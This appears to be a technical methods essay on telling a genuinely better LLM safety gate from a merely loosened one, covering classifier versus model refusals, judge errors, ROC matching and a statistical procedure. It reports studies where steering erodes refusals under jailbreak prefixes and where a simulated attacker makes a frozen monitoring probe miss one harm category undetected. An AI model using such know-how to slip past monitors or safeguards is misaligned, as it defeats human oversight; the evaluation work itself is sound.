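Outsiders usually can't see the gate's scores in commercial models, but they can sometimes see which layer of the system refused. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* studies whether a model that has refused a large request will then grant a smaller one. It first ran 7,664 prompts from public test sets through six models and used the metadata returned with each reply to separate blocks by the provider's input classifier, refusals written by the model, and blocks by a filter on the finished output. Claude Opus 5 was the only model with a substantial share of classifier blocks.

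| Prompts given to Opus 5 | Blocked by the classifier | Refused in writing by the model | Total | Model's refusal rate on unblocked prompts (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR-Bench-Hard (harmless) | 17.4% | 6.2% | 23.6% | 7.5% |
| FalseReject (harmless) | 13.0% | 15.7% | 28.7% | 18.0% |
| StrongREJECT (harmful) | 16.3% | 80.8% | 97.1% | 96.5% |
| HarmBench (harmful) | 34.6% | 59.7% | 94.3% | 91.3% |

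The classifier made 74% of the refusals on OR-Bench-Hard but only 37% of those on HarmBench. It blocked about the same share of harmless OR-Bench-Hard prompts as of harmful StrongREJECT prompts, so judged alone it would look almost useless for telling those two sets apart. The whole system separates them very well. A likely reason is that the classifier covers only certain kinds of harm and leaves the rest to the model.

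Suppose Anthropic loosened this classifier until it blocked half as many prompts, and the model refused the newly unblocked ones as often as it refuses others. Over-refusal on OR-Bench-Hard would fall from 23.6% to about 15.6%. On HarmBench, the classifier's TPR would drop from 34.6% to 17.3%, but the system would still refuse 92.8% of the prompts, down from 94.3%. A comparison that held the classifier's TPR fixed would rule out this change, while one based on the whole system's refusal rate would show a loss of only 1.5 points. The HarmBench prompts here are plain requests, however, and the classifier matters far more against a jailbreak that gets past the model.

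The metadata show which layer acted first, but not which layer caused the refusal, because Opus 5 might have refused some of the blocked prompts anyway. In the 80-prompt reconstruction of the Falcon-Mamba test, the gate made 17 of the canned system's 38 refusals, but only 12 of those 17 would have disappeared without it. Measuring how many refusals depend on the gate for Opus 5 would require running the blocked prompts with the classifier switched off.

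A model's own refusals can also change without any change to the system. The *Door-in-the-Face* study asked each model 60 questions that called for a harsh opinion of a real institution. Opus 5 answered 29.3% of the time when asked directly and 65.8% of the time when asked after a more extreme version, which it usually declined at least in part. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 24.7% to 1.7%. So an evaluator who tests single prompts before an intervention and longer conversations after it may find a large change in over-refusal that the intervention didn't cause. The study analysed only the refusals that the models wrote, which is the right level for its question because a classifier block doesn't respond to such persuasion.

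### How judges distort the rates

A gate's decisions are logged, so calculating its TPR and FPR requires only labels for the prompts. Measuring refusal rates also requires a judge, whose mistakes affect both sides of the comparison.

In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) steered models towards refusing and counted refusals by searching for stock phrases. They checked the search against an independent judge on 160 replies. The search had a precision of 97.9%, but it found only 57.5% of the refusals. It missed refusals that contained no stock phrase, such as objections that a request promoted a stereotype.

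In the running example, a search with these error rates would measure 54.7% of harmful prompts as refused instead of 95%, and 21.6% of harmless ones instead of 36.1%. The estimated d′ would be 0.9 instead of 2. If the error rates stayed constant, a matched comparison would still be fairly reliable, because equal measured rates would still mean equal true rates, and a difference in over-refusal would shrink to 56% of its true size without changing direction.

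An error that changes with the intervention does more damage. If the system used stock phrases before a change and softer wording after it, the measured rates could fall from 95% and 36.1% to 54.7% and 21.6%, as if the gate were much looser, even though the system refused the same prompts. Strong steering may have a similar effect, since it can turn replies into repetitive nonsense, which contains no refusal phrases. In the check by Khan and colleagues, agreement fell to 60% and then 50% at the two highest steering strengths. Half the replies at each strength were refusals, so a search that never found a refusal would also have scored 50%.

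Bosco and Srinivasan found this artefact when they turned up the steering behind their gate. Above the strength they chose, the replies became incoherent, and their search for refusal phrases recorded more successful attacks and less over-refusal, even though the replies were no use to anyone. They therefore reported results only at the strength where replies stayed coherent, and confirmed the attack results there by rescoring 50 replies with Llama Guard, a model that classifies unsafe content.

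A test that steered the inputs to part of several Falcon-Mamba layers, without a gate, shows roughly how large the problem is. Without steering, the jailbreak always succeeded and the model refused 13.3% of harmless prompts.

| Steering strength | Attack success | Over-refusal | Replies that passed a repetition check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 87.5% | 46.7% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 57.5% | 100% | 100% |
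| 1 | 100% | 0% | 51.4% |
| 2 | 100% | 0% | 87.1% |
| 4 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Up to a strength of 0.5, the model refuses more prompts of both kinds, as expected. At 1, it refuses neither kind. An evaluator who saw only the two refusal rates might conclude that the developer had removed the safeguard, when the push towards refusal had doubled. The usual remedy is to check replies for repetition, but most replies at a strength of 2 passed that check, which can miss text that is varied but meaningless.

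Judges that read the whole reply avoid some of these errors but make others. In one experiment, Bosco and Srinivasan removed either the refusal direction or a random direction from the activations of another model, RWKV-6, and measured how often it then helped with harmful requests. A phrase search of the first 200 characters gave 28.3% for the refusal direction and 0.7% for the random one. Llama Guard gave 54.7% and 32.3%, and two human raters gave 60.7% and 5.9%, though the human figures come from only 28 and 17 replies. The search missed replies that opened with an apology and then complied, while Llama Guard apparently counted many safe replies as harmful. If a study measures the reduction in over-refusal with one judge and safety with another, the two results could therefore be wrong in different directions.

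Human checks don't support a universal correction either. For Falcon-Mamba, Llama Guard disagreed with the human consensus on five replies, all of them safe replies that it had labelled harmful. In the *Door-in-the-Face* study, which used pairs of language models as judges, the human reader disagreed with the judges on eight replies, and considered seven of them compliant when the judges had labelled them declined. An evaluator needs to check the judge on replies from both versions of the system and count broken text separately from refusals and answers.

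### Choosing the level

The appropriate match depends on what the developer claims to have improved:

| Claim | Hold fixed | Compare |
|---|---|---|
| The detector separates prompts better | TPR of the gate | FPR of the gate |
| The response to flagged prompts is better | Detector, threshold and underlying model | Refusals and quality of replies on flagged prompts |
| The model itself refuses more accurately | Its refusal rate on harmful prompts, with the gate off | Its refusal rate on harmless prompts, with the gate off |
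| Users get fewer mistaken refusals at no cost in safety | The system's refusal rate on harmful prompts | Over-refusal |

Developers most often make the last claim, and a matched gate can't support it unless the model's own refusals also stayed the same. But matching the whole system isn't always possible, because a gate that only adds refusals can't bring the system's refusal rate on harmful prompts below the model's own. If the old system refused 98% of harmful prompts and the new model refuses 99% with no gate, no threshold will produce a match. The developer can still report the new system's over-refusal with the gate off. If that is lower than the old system's, the new system refuses more harmful prompts and fewer harmless ones. If it is higher, the evaluator would have to make the model less strict before comparing the two systems at 98%.

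## Which harmful prompts the match must cover

A TPR depends on which harmful prompts the test includes, so the result of matching does too, whether an evaluator matches the gate or the whole system. A gate that catches 95% of plainly worded requests for weapons instructions may catch far fewer when the same requests are presented as fiction or combined with a jailbreak.

Suppose a test set has 500 plain harmful prompts and 500 disguised ones, and the old gate catches 95% of each. After an intervention, the gate catches 100% of the plain prompts and 90% of the disguised ones. It catches 950 of the 1,000 prompts both times, so the TPR is matched, but the number of disguised prompts it misses has doubled from 25 to 50. If disguised prompts are a share w of all harmful prompts, the change in TPR, in percentage points, is

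5 · (1 − w) − 5 · w = 5 − 10w

The change in overall TPR is zero only when exactly half of the harmful prompts are disguised. On a service where 90% are disguised, the TPR would fall from 95% to 91%, but an evaluator who tested only plain prompts would report a gain of five points.

A formula from Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, shows how much a match can hide. They use it to compare monitoring probes with a model's own refusals, but the arithmetic works for any two detectors. Let H be the old gate's TPR, k the share of the prompts it caught that the new gate also catches, and g the share of the prompts it missed that the new gate catches. Then

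change in TPR = −H · (1 − k) + (1 − H) · g

Two gates matched on TPR catch the same number of harmful prompts, but they may catch different ones. At a TPR of 95%, each gate misses 50 of 1,000 harmful prompts, so the new gate can miss up to 50 that the old gate caught, provided it catches as many that the old gate missed. Those newly missed prompts may all be of one kind, so a category that makes up 5% of the harmful prompts could go from fully caught to entirely missed without changing the TPR.

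An attacker could cause such a loss deliberately. Shire and Kim simulated an attacker who controls a model update and wants a frozen probe to miss one category of harm. For one of the three categories they targeted, the attack succeeded in three of five runs, and neither the AUROC check nor the check on the estimated FPR raised an alarm. They afterwards added a check on labelled harmful prompts from all three categories, which caught the loss.

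### Matching on plain prompts alone

The gate can lose disguised prompts even if the detector gets no worse at recognising them. In the running example, suppose half the harmful prompts are plain and half are disguised, and both halves start with a mean score of 2. Retraining raises the mean for plain prompts to 2.5 and changes nothing else. The developer then has to decide which prompts to match on:

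| Matched on | Threshold | Plain prompts caught | Disguised prompts caught | FPR of the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Before retraining) | 0.355 | 95% | 95% | 36.1% |
| Plain prompts | 0.855 | 95% | 87.4% | 19.6% |
| Both halves together | 0.554 | 97.4% | 92.6% | 29.0% |
| Disguised prompts | 0.355 | 98.4% | 95% | 36.1% |

The last three rows use the same detector, yet the reduction in FPR is 16.5 points, 7 points or nothing. If the developer matches on plain prompts, the improvement on those prompts justifies a higher threshold, which lets more disguised prompts through. The detector did get better at separating plain harmful prompts from harmless ones, but a developer who promises to catch as many disguised prompts as before can't raise the threshold at all.

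### Steering that preserves refusals until someone adds a jailbreak

The best evidence that this problem occurs in practice comes from steering. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) tested five steering methods for reducing over-refusal on four open-weight models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. These methods act on every prompt, so they aren't gates.

Goyal and Daumé took care to preserve refusals of harmful requests. One of the five methods, Wang and colleagues' single-vector partial orthogonalisation, does this by design. For the other four, Goyal and Daumé added harmful requests paired with refusals to the examples each method learned its vector from. They then chose settings that made the model answer many harmless look-alikes and few harmful requests.

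They measured safety with Llama Guard 2, first on plain requests from JailbreakBench and then on 100 harmful requests combined with 25 jailbreak prefixes. Partial orthogonalisation gave these results, with all scores on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Model | Steering | OR-Bench-Hard compliance | Safety on plain requests | Safety with jailbreak prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 0.43 | 0.97 | 0.55 |
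| | Partial orthogonalisation | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 0.52 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| | Partial orthogonalisation | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.48 |

On Llama, steering raised compliance with harmless prompts by 0.57, while safety fell by 0.03 on plain requests and by 0.25 with jailbreak prefixes. Measured on plain requests alone, this would look like a large improvement at a nearly matched rate. On Qwen, steering raised compliance with harmless prompts by 0.35 and safety on plain requests by 0.05, but safety with jailbreak prefixes fell by 0.12. An evaluator who saw only the two gains would conclude that Qwen had become better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, since a threshold shift can't produce both gains. That may well be true for plain requests.

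Across the study's 20 combinations of method and model, safety on plain requests rose in nine, but safety with jailbreak prefixes fell in all 20, by between 0.05 and 0.30. Adding training examples to preserve refusals seems to have helped little. In an earlier version of the paper, Goyal and Daumé report that the four adapted methods reduced Llama-3.1-8B's safety with jailbreaks by 0.27 to 0.32 without the extra examples and by 0.19 to 0.30 with them.

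The two safety scores on Llama fell by different amounts partly because they started at different levels. A score of 0.97 is close to the maximum, so it falls less than a score of 0.55 when the model becomes slightly less ready to refuse prompts of every kind. If the safety scores are roughly refusal rates, the drop from 0.97 to 0.94 is a shift of about 0.33 on the z scale. The same shift would lower 0.55 to about 0.42, but the actual score was 0.30. A uniform shift therefore explains perhaps half of the loss, though a drop of 0.03 is too small to measure the shift precisely. It explains none of the loss on Qwen, where the two safety scores moved in opposite directions.

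Goyal and Daumé suggest a reason. When they plotted the models' activations in two dimensions, harmful requests with jailbreak prefixes lay much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful ones did. A vector that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests will therefore also affect harmful ones with jailbreak prefixes. The plot is only suggestive, because two dimensions can't show everything that separates these prompts.

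If a gate's detector gives jailbroken prompts similarly low scores, they will be among the first harmful prompts to get past the gate when the developer raises the threshold. Plain harmful prompts, which score far above the threshold, would hardly be affected. This is an inference from steering, though, and Goyal and Daumé didn't test a gate.

### When ROC curves cross

The choice of TPR can also determine which detector performs better. If two ROC curves cross, each detector is better over part of the range, as *Prudence When Assuming Normality* (2019) explains. The area under the curves doesn't show this. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, shows two curves with equal areas, but with FPR held below 10%, one reaches a TPR of 80% and the other only 50%.

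For normally distributed scores, the crossing point is easy to calculate, because each ROC curve is a straight line on z axes. With harmless scores standardised, and μ and s again the mean and standard deviation of harmful ones, the line is

z(TPR) = (μ + z(FPR)) / s

Two such lines cross once unless they have the same slope, which means the same s. The invented pair of detectors used earlier to compare the two kinds of matching had means of 2 and 2.3 and standard deviations of 1 and 1.5. Setting the two lines equal gives

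z(FPR) + 2 = (z(FPR) + 2.3) / 1.5

so z(FPR) is −1.4, and the curves cross at an FPR of 8.1% and a TPR of 72.6%. The new detector is better at any TPR below 72.6% and worse at any TPR above it. A comparison matched at 60% and another matched at 95% would therefore reach opposite conclusions, and both would be correct.

Uneven performance across kinds of harmful prompt can make the curves cross. Suppose an old detector gives plain and disguised prompts the same mean score of 2, while a new one gives plain prompts a mean of 3 and disguised ones a mean of 1, with all standard deviations at 1. If the test set is half plain and half disguised, the curves cross at a TPR of 50%. Below that, most of the prompts the new detector catches are plain, and it raises fewer false alarms than the old one at the same TPR. To reach a TPR of 95%, the new detector must also catch 90% of the disguised prompts,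 which requires a threshold so low that it flags 61% of harmless prompts, compared with 36% for the old detector.

### Reasoning before classifying

Something similar can happen when a language model writes out its reasoning before it classifies a text. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors with and without this step on safety classification (whether a prompt or reply is unsafe) and hallucination detection (whether the source text supports an answer). The tests covered only detectors, so they are relevant to gates but don't measure refusals.

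With reasoning, a version of Llama-3-8B fine-tuned for safety classification was right 80.6% of the time, compared with 76.9% without it. For Lynx-8B, a model fine-tuned to detect hallucinations, the figures were 83.0% and 71.9%. The ranking changed when Chegini and colleagues set each detector's threshold to allow only a small FPR:

| Test | Reasoning | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 3% FPR | TPR at 5% FPR |
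|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, average of nine tests | Yes | 13.8% | 32.2% | 46.0% |
| | No | 40.0% | 54.8% | 62.6% |
| Safety, AegisSafety only | Yes | 22.4% | 56.0% | 73.7% |
| | No | 53.4% | 56.0% | 61.6% |
| Hallucinations, average of six tests | Yes | 35.4% | 53.0% | 60.5% |
| | No | 46.5% | 53.8% | 59.0% |

In the safety average, the detector without reasoning is better at all three settings, so these figures don't show a crossing. On AegisSafety, the two versions tie at 3% and their ranking then reverses. That result is fragile because the published percentages imply a set with only 127 safe texts, so an FPR of 1% allows only one false alarm.

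The crossing on hallucinations is more convincing because the reasoning version's lead grows. At an FPR of 15%, it catches 77.9% of hallucinations, against 71.6% for the version without reasoning. At a matched TPR of 45%, the version without reasoning raises fewer false alarms, but at 70% the version with reasoning probably raises fewer. These figures are averages over separate tests, so they don't exactly describe any single ROC curve.

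Reasoning hurts at strict settings because it tends to make models more confident in their false alarms. Chegini and colleagues stopped the models at several points in their reasoning and asked for a verdict each time. On texts that a model wrongly flagged, its estimate that the text was unsafe tended to rise as the reasoning went on. For one harmless request, which asked for a short video script about making money with AI tools, the estimate rose from 9% to 99%. A threshold high enough to let such harmless texts through also lets many harmful ones through.

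Part of the gain in accuracy comes from the choice of threshold. Chegini and colleagues measured accuracy with both versions' thresholds set to 0.5. On the safety tests, the version without reasoning had a higher average AUROC (0.884 against 0.855) but lower accuracy. On OpenAI's moderation test set, it was 15 points less accurate despite a better AUROC. A threshold of 0.5 was evidently a poor choice for its scores, and moving the threshold should recover some of that accuracy.

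The effect of reasoning also depends on the prompt set. At an FPR of 1%, QwQ-32B, a model built for reasoning, caught fewer hallucinations on average with reasoning than without it (39.2% against 51.8%). But on questions about COVID-19, it caught far more with reasoning (70.6% against 26.6%). Averaging the scores from the two versions gave 58.0% over all six tests, better than either alone. Averaging was not always best on the safety tests, where it caught slightly less than the version of Qwen2.5-32B without reasoning.

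### What a match on named prompt sets can establish

No test set covers every attack, so if developers had to show a match on all possible harmful prompts, nobody could show that a gate had improved. Adding jailbreaks to the test doesn't solve this problem. Goyal and Daumé consider tuning their steering methods on jailbreaks and warn that this may not carry over to new attacks.

The objection applies to general claims of safety but not to narrower ones. Suppose a developer reports that a new gate catches at least as many prompts as the old one on each of three named harmful sets (such as plain requests, role-play and translated requests) and flags fewer prompts from a fourth, harmless set. If sampling error can't explain the difference, the new gate separates those harmful prompts from those harmless ones better than the old gate did at that operating point. Raising the old gate's threshold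 could not have produced this result. Attacks outside the three sets may still get through more often than before, but the finding would still hold for the sets tested.

A loss on one set, however, is enough to refute the claim that an intervention did not reduce safety, while matching results on many sets cannot rule out a loss on untested attacks. It therefore makes sense to choose sets where a loss is plausible or would be especially harmful, even if such prompts are rare in ordinary traffic. Sets on which both gates catch every prompt add little evidence. A single average across sets implicitly assumes how common each kind of attack will be, and reporting each set separately avoids that guess.

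Attackers will also use more role-play if they learn that the gate has become weaker against it, and w in the averaging example will rise. A match on an average weighted by last year's attacks could then be out of date soon after release. Separate rates for each set would still show where the gate had become weaker.

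## How to match the rate and test what remains

If a gate catches 95 of 100 harmful prompts, its underlying TPR could plausibly be anywhere from 88.8% to 97.8%. That range is the 95% Wilson interval, a confidence interval that works well for proportions near 0 or 100%. In the running example, the two ends of the range correspond to FPRs of about 22% and 51%. Two teams could therefore set the same detector to catch 95 of their own 100 harmful prompts and report the same TPR, even though one gate flags far more harmless prompts than the other.

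The error in FPR is larger than the error in TPR because of the shape of the ROC curve. Near a TPR of 95%, each extra point of TPR costs the running example about 3.6 points of FPR:

| Harmful prompts used to set the threshold | Standard error of the TPR | Resulting standard error of the FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.2 points | 7.9 points |
| 1,000 | 0.7 points | 2.5 points |
| 10,000 | 0.2 points | 0.8 points |

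Running both detectors on the same harmful prompts helps reduce this error, because a sample that is unusually easy for one detector is often easy for the other too. Adding harmless prompts doesn't reduce the error.

There is also a small bias. A threshold at the sixth-lowest of 100 harmful scores catches 95 of them, but on new prompts it catches 94.1% on average. In general, a threshold at the k-th lowest of n scores has an average TPR of

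1 − k/(n + 1)

whatever the distribution, provided that there are no ties. To get an average of 95% from 100 prompts, the evaluator should use the fifth-lowest score, which catches 96.

### When the gate catches everything

If a gate catches every harmful prompt in the test, a developer can loosen it by raising the threshold as far as the lowest score among those prompts, and the measured TPR will stay at 100%.

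Suppose an invented gate separates prompts much better than the running example, with harmful scores averaging 5 instead of 2. It flags 15.9% of harmless prompts at a threshold of 1, but only 0.8% at 2.4. In a test with 100 harmful prompts, it will almost certainly catch all of them at the first threshold and has a 63% chance of doing so at the second. But its true miss rate on harmful prompts rises from about 3 in 100,000 to about 5 in 1,000.

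*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 47 sets of three protein-design requests. Each set used similar wording for a benign, a borderline and a dual-use target (one with potential for misuse). Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 all refused 100% of the dual-use requests, but they refused 32.9%, 33.3% and 76.6% of the benign ones, respectively. If the releases had come in the opposite order, Anthropic could have reported that over-refusal fell from 77% to 33% at a perfectly matched TPR. Either a looser threshold or a better detector could produce those figures.

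Youden's J, which is TPR minus FPR, depends on the threshold as well as the detector. In the running example, moving the threshold from 0.355 to 1 raises J from 0.589 to 0.683 without any change in the detector. Weidener and colleagues conclude that Opus 4.7 discriminates worse, because J fell from 0.667 to 0.234. The results were certainly worse for users on these prompts, but with TPR at its ceiling, J can't show whether Opus 4.7's filter has a worse ROC curve or sits at a stricter point on the same one.

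Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 prompts that any well-aligned model should refuse, and gave each prompt to each model five times. Seven models, including all four from Anthropic, refused in all 75 trials, and the paper reports a Wilson interval of 95.1% to 100% for their refusal rate. That calculation treats the 75 trials as independent. If a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, there are only 15 independent observations, and the interval becomes 79.6% to 100%.

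For Anthropic's models, 15 is probably closer to the truth, because all their refusals on this set came from content filtering in Anthropic's infrastructure. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026), a separate study of Opus 4.5, gave the model 120 prompts three times each and found that the provider's decision to refuse never varied between repeats of the same prompt.

A set of 15 prompts is useful for finding models with almost no safeguards, and it found three that refused only one trial in 75. But it's far too small for matching, since a gate with a true TPR of 90% would still catch all 15 about one time in five.

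When a gate already catches 100% of the harmful prompts, the evaluator needs harder ones that score near the threshold. If the scores are available, the evaluator can instead lower the target, say to 95%, and adjust both gates' thresholds to meet it. Matching at exactly 100% works poorly because the threshold then depends on the single lowest harmful score. With 100 harmful prompts in the running example, the FPR at that score would commonly fall between 53% and 83%.

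### Ties and interpolation

Some detectors have no threshold that meets the 95% target exactly. Suppose a language model rates prompts for harm in whole numbers from 0 to 10. Flagging prompts rated 7 or higher catches 97% of harmful prompts but also flags 40% of harmless ones, while flagging those rated 8 or higher catches 91% of harmful prompts and flags 22% of harmless ones.

The simplest remedy is to match the other detector's TPR to this one's, at 97% and again at 91%. An evaluator could also flag a random two thirds of the prompts that score exactly 7, which gives a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 34%. This point is on the straight line between the two operating points on the ROC curve, so interpolated points on that line correspond to gates that someone could run.

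Interpolating rates along the threshold scale is an error. Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, found it while testing DonkeyRail, a public guardrail that flags an AI agent's reply when it copies too much text from retrieved records. When the requested threshold wasn't among those stored with the ROC curve, DonkeyRail's evaluation code interpolated linearly between the rates at the nearest two. The published operating points of all 21 versions of the classifier came from this calculation.

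One version had a reported FPR of 50.0% at a threshold of 0.5, but Xiao counted its decisions directly and found 23 false alarms among 1,500 harmless examples, or 1.5%. That version applies a single cutoff to one measure of text overlap, so it can give only two scores. A threshold of 0.5 falls about midway between them, so the code reported roughly the average of the FPR at the higher score (1.5%) and the FPR at the lower one (100%).

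Most of the other errors were probably smaller. A version with three measures had a reported FPR of 2.2% and an actual FPR of 1.9%. But direct counting changed the FPR in 19 of the 21 versions, and either the FPR or the TPR in all of them. The error didn't affect the AUROC. The safe practice is to apply the rule "flag if the score is at or above the threshold" to every prompt and count the flagged prompts.

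### Thresholds that don't transfer

A threshold can also be accurate on the prompts used to choose it and wrong on others. Xiao set a second threshold for DonkeyRail just above the fourth-highest score among 192 legitimate replies. This allows at most three false alarms, but there were none, so the four highest scores must have been tied. On 192 replies to new request templates, with source records in new formats, the same procedure gave 15 false alarms for one language model's replies and 69 for another's. The confidence interval for zero false alarms in 192 replies only goes up to 2%, so chance variation in the calibration sample can't plausibly explain rates of 8% and 36%.

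In an earlier test, Xiao used the same request templates for calibration and testing, and the resulting threshold gave no false alarms on the test replies. The two tests differed in other ways too, but the contrast suggests that a random split can hide a threshold's failure to transfer if variants of one template end up on both sides.

Weng, Li and Martin (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, found something similar with seven models that classify images, or images with questions, as safe or unsafe. They set thresholds for an FPR of 5% on training data from one benchmark. On new images from that benchmark, the FPR averaged over the models was 5.4% to 6.0%. On a second benchmark, it was 16.2% to 17.4%. Converting the scores into calibrated probabilities first didn't help, as the two methods gave FPRs of 17.4% and 19.5% on the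 second benchmark.

This can make two detectors look matched when they aren't. On the second benchmark, averaging the scores from 15 wordings of the classification prompt caught 40.7% of unsafe inputs, compared with 35.6% for the best single wording chosen for the 5% target. But averaging also flagged more safe inputs. When Weng and colleagues compared the two at equal FPRs on that benchmark, averaging was better at 5% and 10% and worse at 1%.

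Their study also found that rewording the classification prompt without altering the task changed the estimated probability that an input was unsafe, with a standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.30 for a typical input. A developer who rewrites the instructions of a gate based on a language model should therefore treat the gate as a new detector and match the rate again.

Choosing thresholds on the test data hides the transfer problem. Weng and colleagues used the test labels this way to compare detectors at equal FPRs, which is reasonable for describing two detectors but doesn't show what rates a developer would have achieved. The problem is worse when the evaluator also picks the best of several variants. With 100 harmful prompts, the standard error in the first table is 7.9 points. If ten equally good detectors have independent errors of that size, the highest-scoring one will look about 12 points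 better than it is.

### Choosing a threshold with a confidence bound

Mahato's study of biology assistants allows for sampling error when it sets a threshold. It tested separate controllers that can warn about, edit or refuse a model's draft answer, but only when a risk score reaches the threshold. The aim was to intervene on at most 20% of legitimate questions, counting refusals by the model's provider.

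For each of 22 thresholds fixed in advance, Mahato counted the interventions on a calibration set and calculated a Clopper–Pearson upper bound, the highest true rate reasonably consistent with that count. The procedure picks the strictest threshold with a bound of 20% or less, or returns "infeasible" if there is none. A search over many thresholds is likely to find one that looks good by luck, so the procedure divides the permitted 5% chance of error by the number of thresholds and by the number of model-controller pairs.

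An evaluator could adapt this to harmful prompts by picking the loosest threshold with a *lower* bound on TPR of at least 95%. This needs more prompts than many studies have. Even if the gate catches every harmful prompt, the evaluator needs at least 59 of them for a single threshold and at least 119 for a search over 22 thresholds.

The chosen threshold can still be unstable. When Mahato resampled the 90 calibration questions, one controller got the same threshold in 94.9% of resamples with Gemini 3.5 Flash, but in only 56.7% with o4-mini. For o4-mini with the same controller, enlarging the correction from 16 model-controller pairs to 24 moved the threshold from 0.35 to 0.75. The gap between interventions on dual-use and benign requests then fell from 57.4 to 27.7 points.

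The bound also applies only to questions like those in the calibration set. Two configurations with Opus 4.5 met the 20% limit on ordinary biology questions, but later intervened on 40.4% and 29.8% of the benign questions in a set that pairs them with closely matched harmful ones. Most of those interventions were refusals by the provider, so changing the controller's threshold could not have fixed the problem.

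Two gates can also meet the same lower bound with different true TPRs. With a bound of 95%, their true TPRs might be 96% and 99%, which in the running example correspond to FPRs of 40% and 63%. A confidence bound is a good way to set a gate's threshold before deployment, but a comparison of two detectors should aim for the same TPR in both and report how far each was from that target.

### The procedure

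The following steps separate a better detector from a looser gate when the evaluator has the scores of both detectors:

1. Fix the harmful and harmless prompt sets before running the new gate on them. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 96% of RefusalBench's 15 control prompts but only 17% of its dual-use requests, so someone who chooses the harmful set afterwards can choose the answer. Fix the target TPR too, normally the rate of the old gate, and state what difference in TPR will count as equal and what difference in FPR will count as negligible.

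2. Split the prompts into a calibration set and a test set. Keep variants of the same template together. Then repeat the test on prompts from another source, to see whether the match transfers.

3. On the calibration set, find the TPR of each gate at its deployed threshold. Then set each detector to the other's rate as well. This gives two thresholds per detector.

4. Run all four combinations on the test set and count the flagged prompts of each kind. Defining the combinations by TPR makes the scale of the scores irrelevant.

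5. Plot both ROC curves on the test set around the target, for example from a TPR of 85% to 99%. If they cross there, report the verdict on both sides of the crossing.

6. Resample the prompts with replacement a few thousand times. Each time a prompt is drawn, take both detectors' scores for it, and treat all the variants of a template as one unit. In every resample, choose the matched thresholds again on the calibration prompts before counting on the test prompts. Weng and colleagues kept their thresholds fixed while resampling and acknowledge that their intervals leave out this uncertainty.

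7. Check that the matched TPRs really are equal on the test set. A non-significant difference isn't enough. The whole confidence interval for the difference has to lie inside the margin from step 1.

8. Repeat the comparison for each group of harmful prompts and for the whole system, where over-refusal replaces FPR. Both of Mahato's successful configurations seemed to discriminate well, but the provider had refused every dual-use request before either controller saw it.

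Step 1 should also include a check that the margins make sense together. With a two-point margin on TPR, loosening the running example's gate from a TPR of 95% to 93% would count as no change in TPR, even though it lowers the FPR by six points, from 36.1% to 30.0%. A TPR match within the margin therefore isn't sufficient by itself, and the verdict should be based on FPR at the matched rate.

### An invented data set worked through

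Suppose a developer has retrained the detector from the running example and raised its threshold from 0.355 to 1.02. The evaluator has 2,000 harmful prompts for calibration, and another 2,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless prompts for testing. Before the test, the evaluator decides to treat TPRs as equal if they are within two points of each other, and FPRs as equal if they are within five.

On the calibration prompts, the old gate catches 95% and the new one 90%. The evaluator therefore looks for a threshold at which the old detector catches 90%, and one at which the new detector catches 95%. All counts below are invented test results:

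| Detector | Rate on calibration prompts | Threshold | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old (as deployed) | 95% | 0.355 | 1,902 (95.1%) | 720 (36.0%) |
| Old | 90% | 0.70 | 1,802 (90.1%) | 480 (24.0%) |
| New | 95% | 0.67 | 1,898 (94.9%) | 508 (25.4%) |
| New (as deployed) | 90% | 1.02 | 1,796 (89.8%) | 310 (15.5%) |

The developer could report that FPR fell from 36.0% to 15.5%. But at the matched rate of 95%, it fell only to 25.4%, an improvement of 10.6 points. At 90%, the improvement is 8.5 points.

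To put an interval around the 10.6 points, the evaluator needs to know how often the two gates disagree. Suppose that at the matched rate only the old gate flags 340 of the harmless prompts and only the new one flags 128. If the thresholds were known exactly, the standard error of the gain would be

√(340 + 128 − 212²/2,000) / 2,000 = 1.1 points

where 212 is the difference between 340 and 128. But the thresholds came from a sample. Suppose also that, of the harmful test prompts, only the old gate catches 60 and only the new gate catches 56. With that much disagreement, and the slopes of the two ROC curves near a TPR of 95%, choosing the thresholds adds an error of about 1.8 points. The total standard error is then √(1.1² + 1.8²), or 2.1 points.

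The 95% interval for the gain is therefore about 6.5 to 14.7 points. With fixed thresholds it would have been 8.5 to 12.7, about half as wide. These figures come from a normal approximation, and resampling might give slightly different ones. Most of the uncertainty comes from the harmful prompts used for calibration, so collecting more of those would reduce it most.

The matched TPRs differ by 0.2 points, with an interval from −1.7 to +1.3, which is within the two-point margin. Even a true shortfall of 1.7 points would explain only about six points of the gain.

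Between the deployed gates, however, TPR fell by 5.3 points. If the old gate alone catches 140 harmful prompts and the new gate alone catches 34, the interval for the fall is 4.0 to 6.6 points, well outside the margin. The new detector is better, but the developer has also loosened the gate.

### The decision rule

The verdict depends on two intervals, one for the fall in FPR at the matched TPR and one for the change in TPR between the deployed gates:

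| FPR at the matched TPR | TPR of the deployed gates | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Lower, with the whole interval above zero | New gate at most the margin below the old one | Real gain |
| Lower, with the whole interval above zero | New gate below the old one by more than the margin | Both |
| The same, with the whole interval inside the FPR margin | Any, provided that FPR fell at the deployed thresholds | Threshold effect |
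| Anything else | Any | Undecided |

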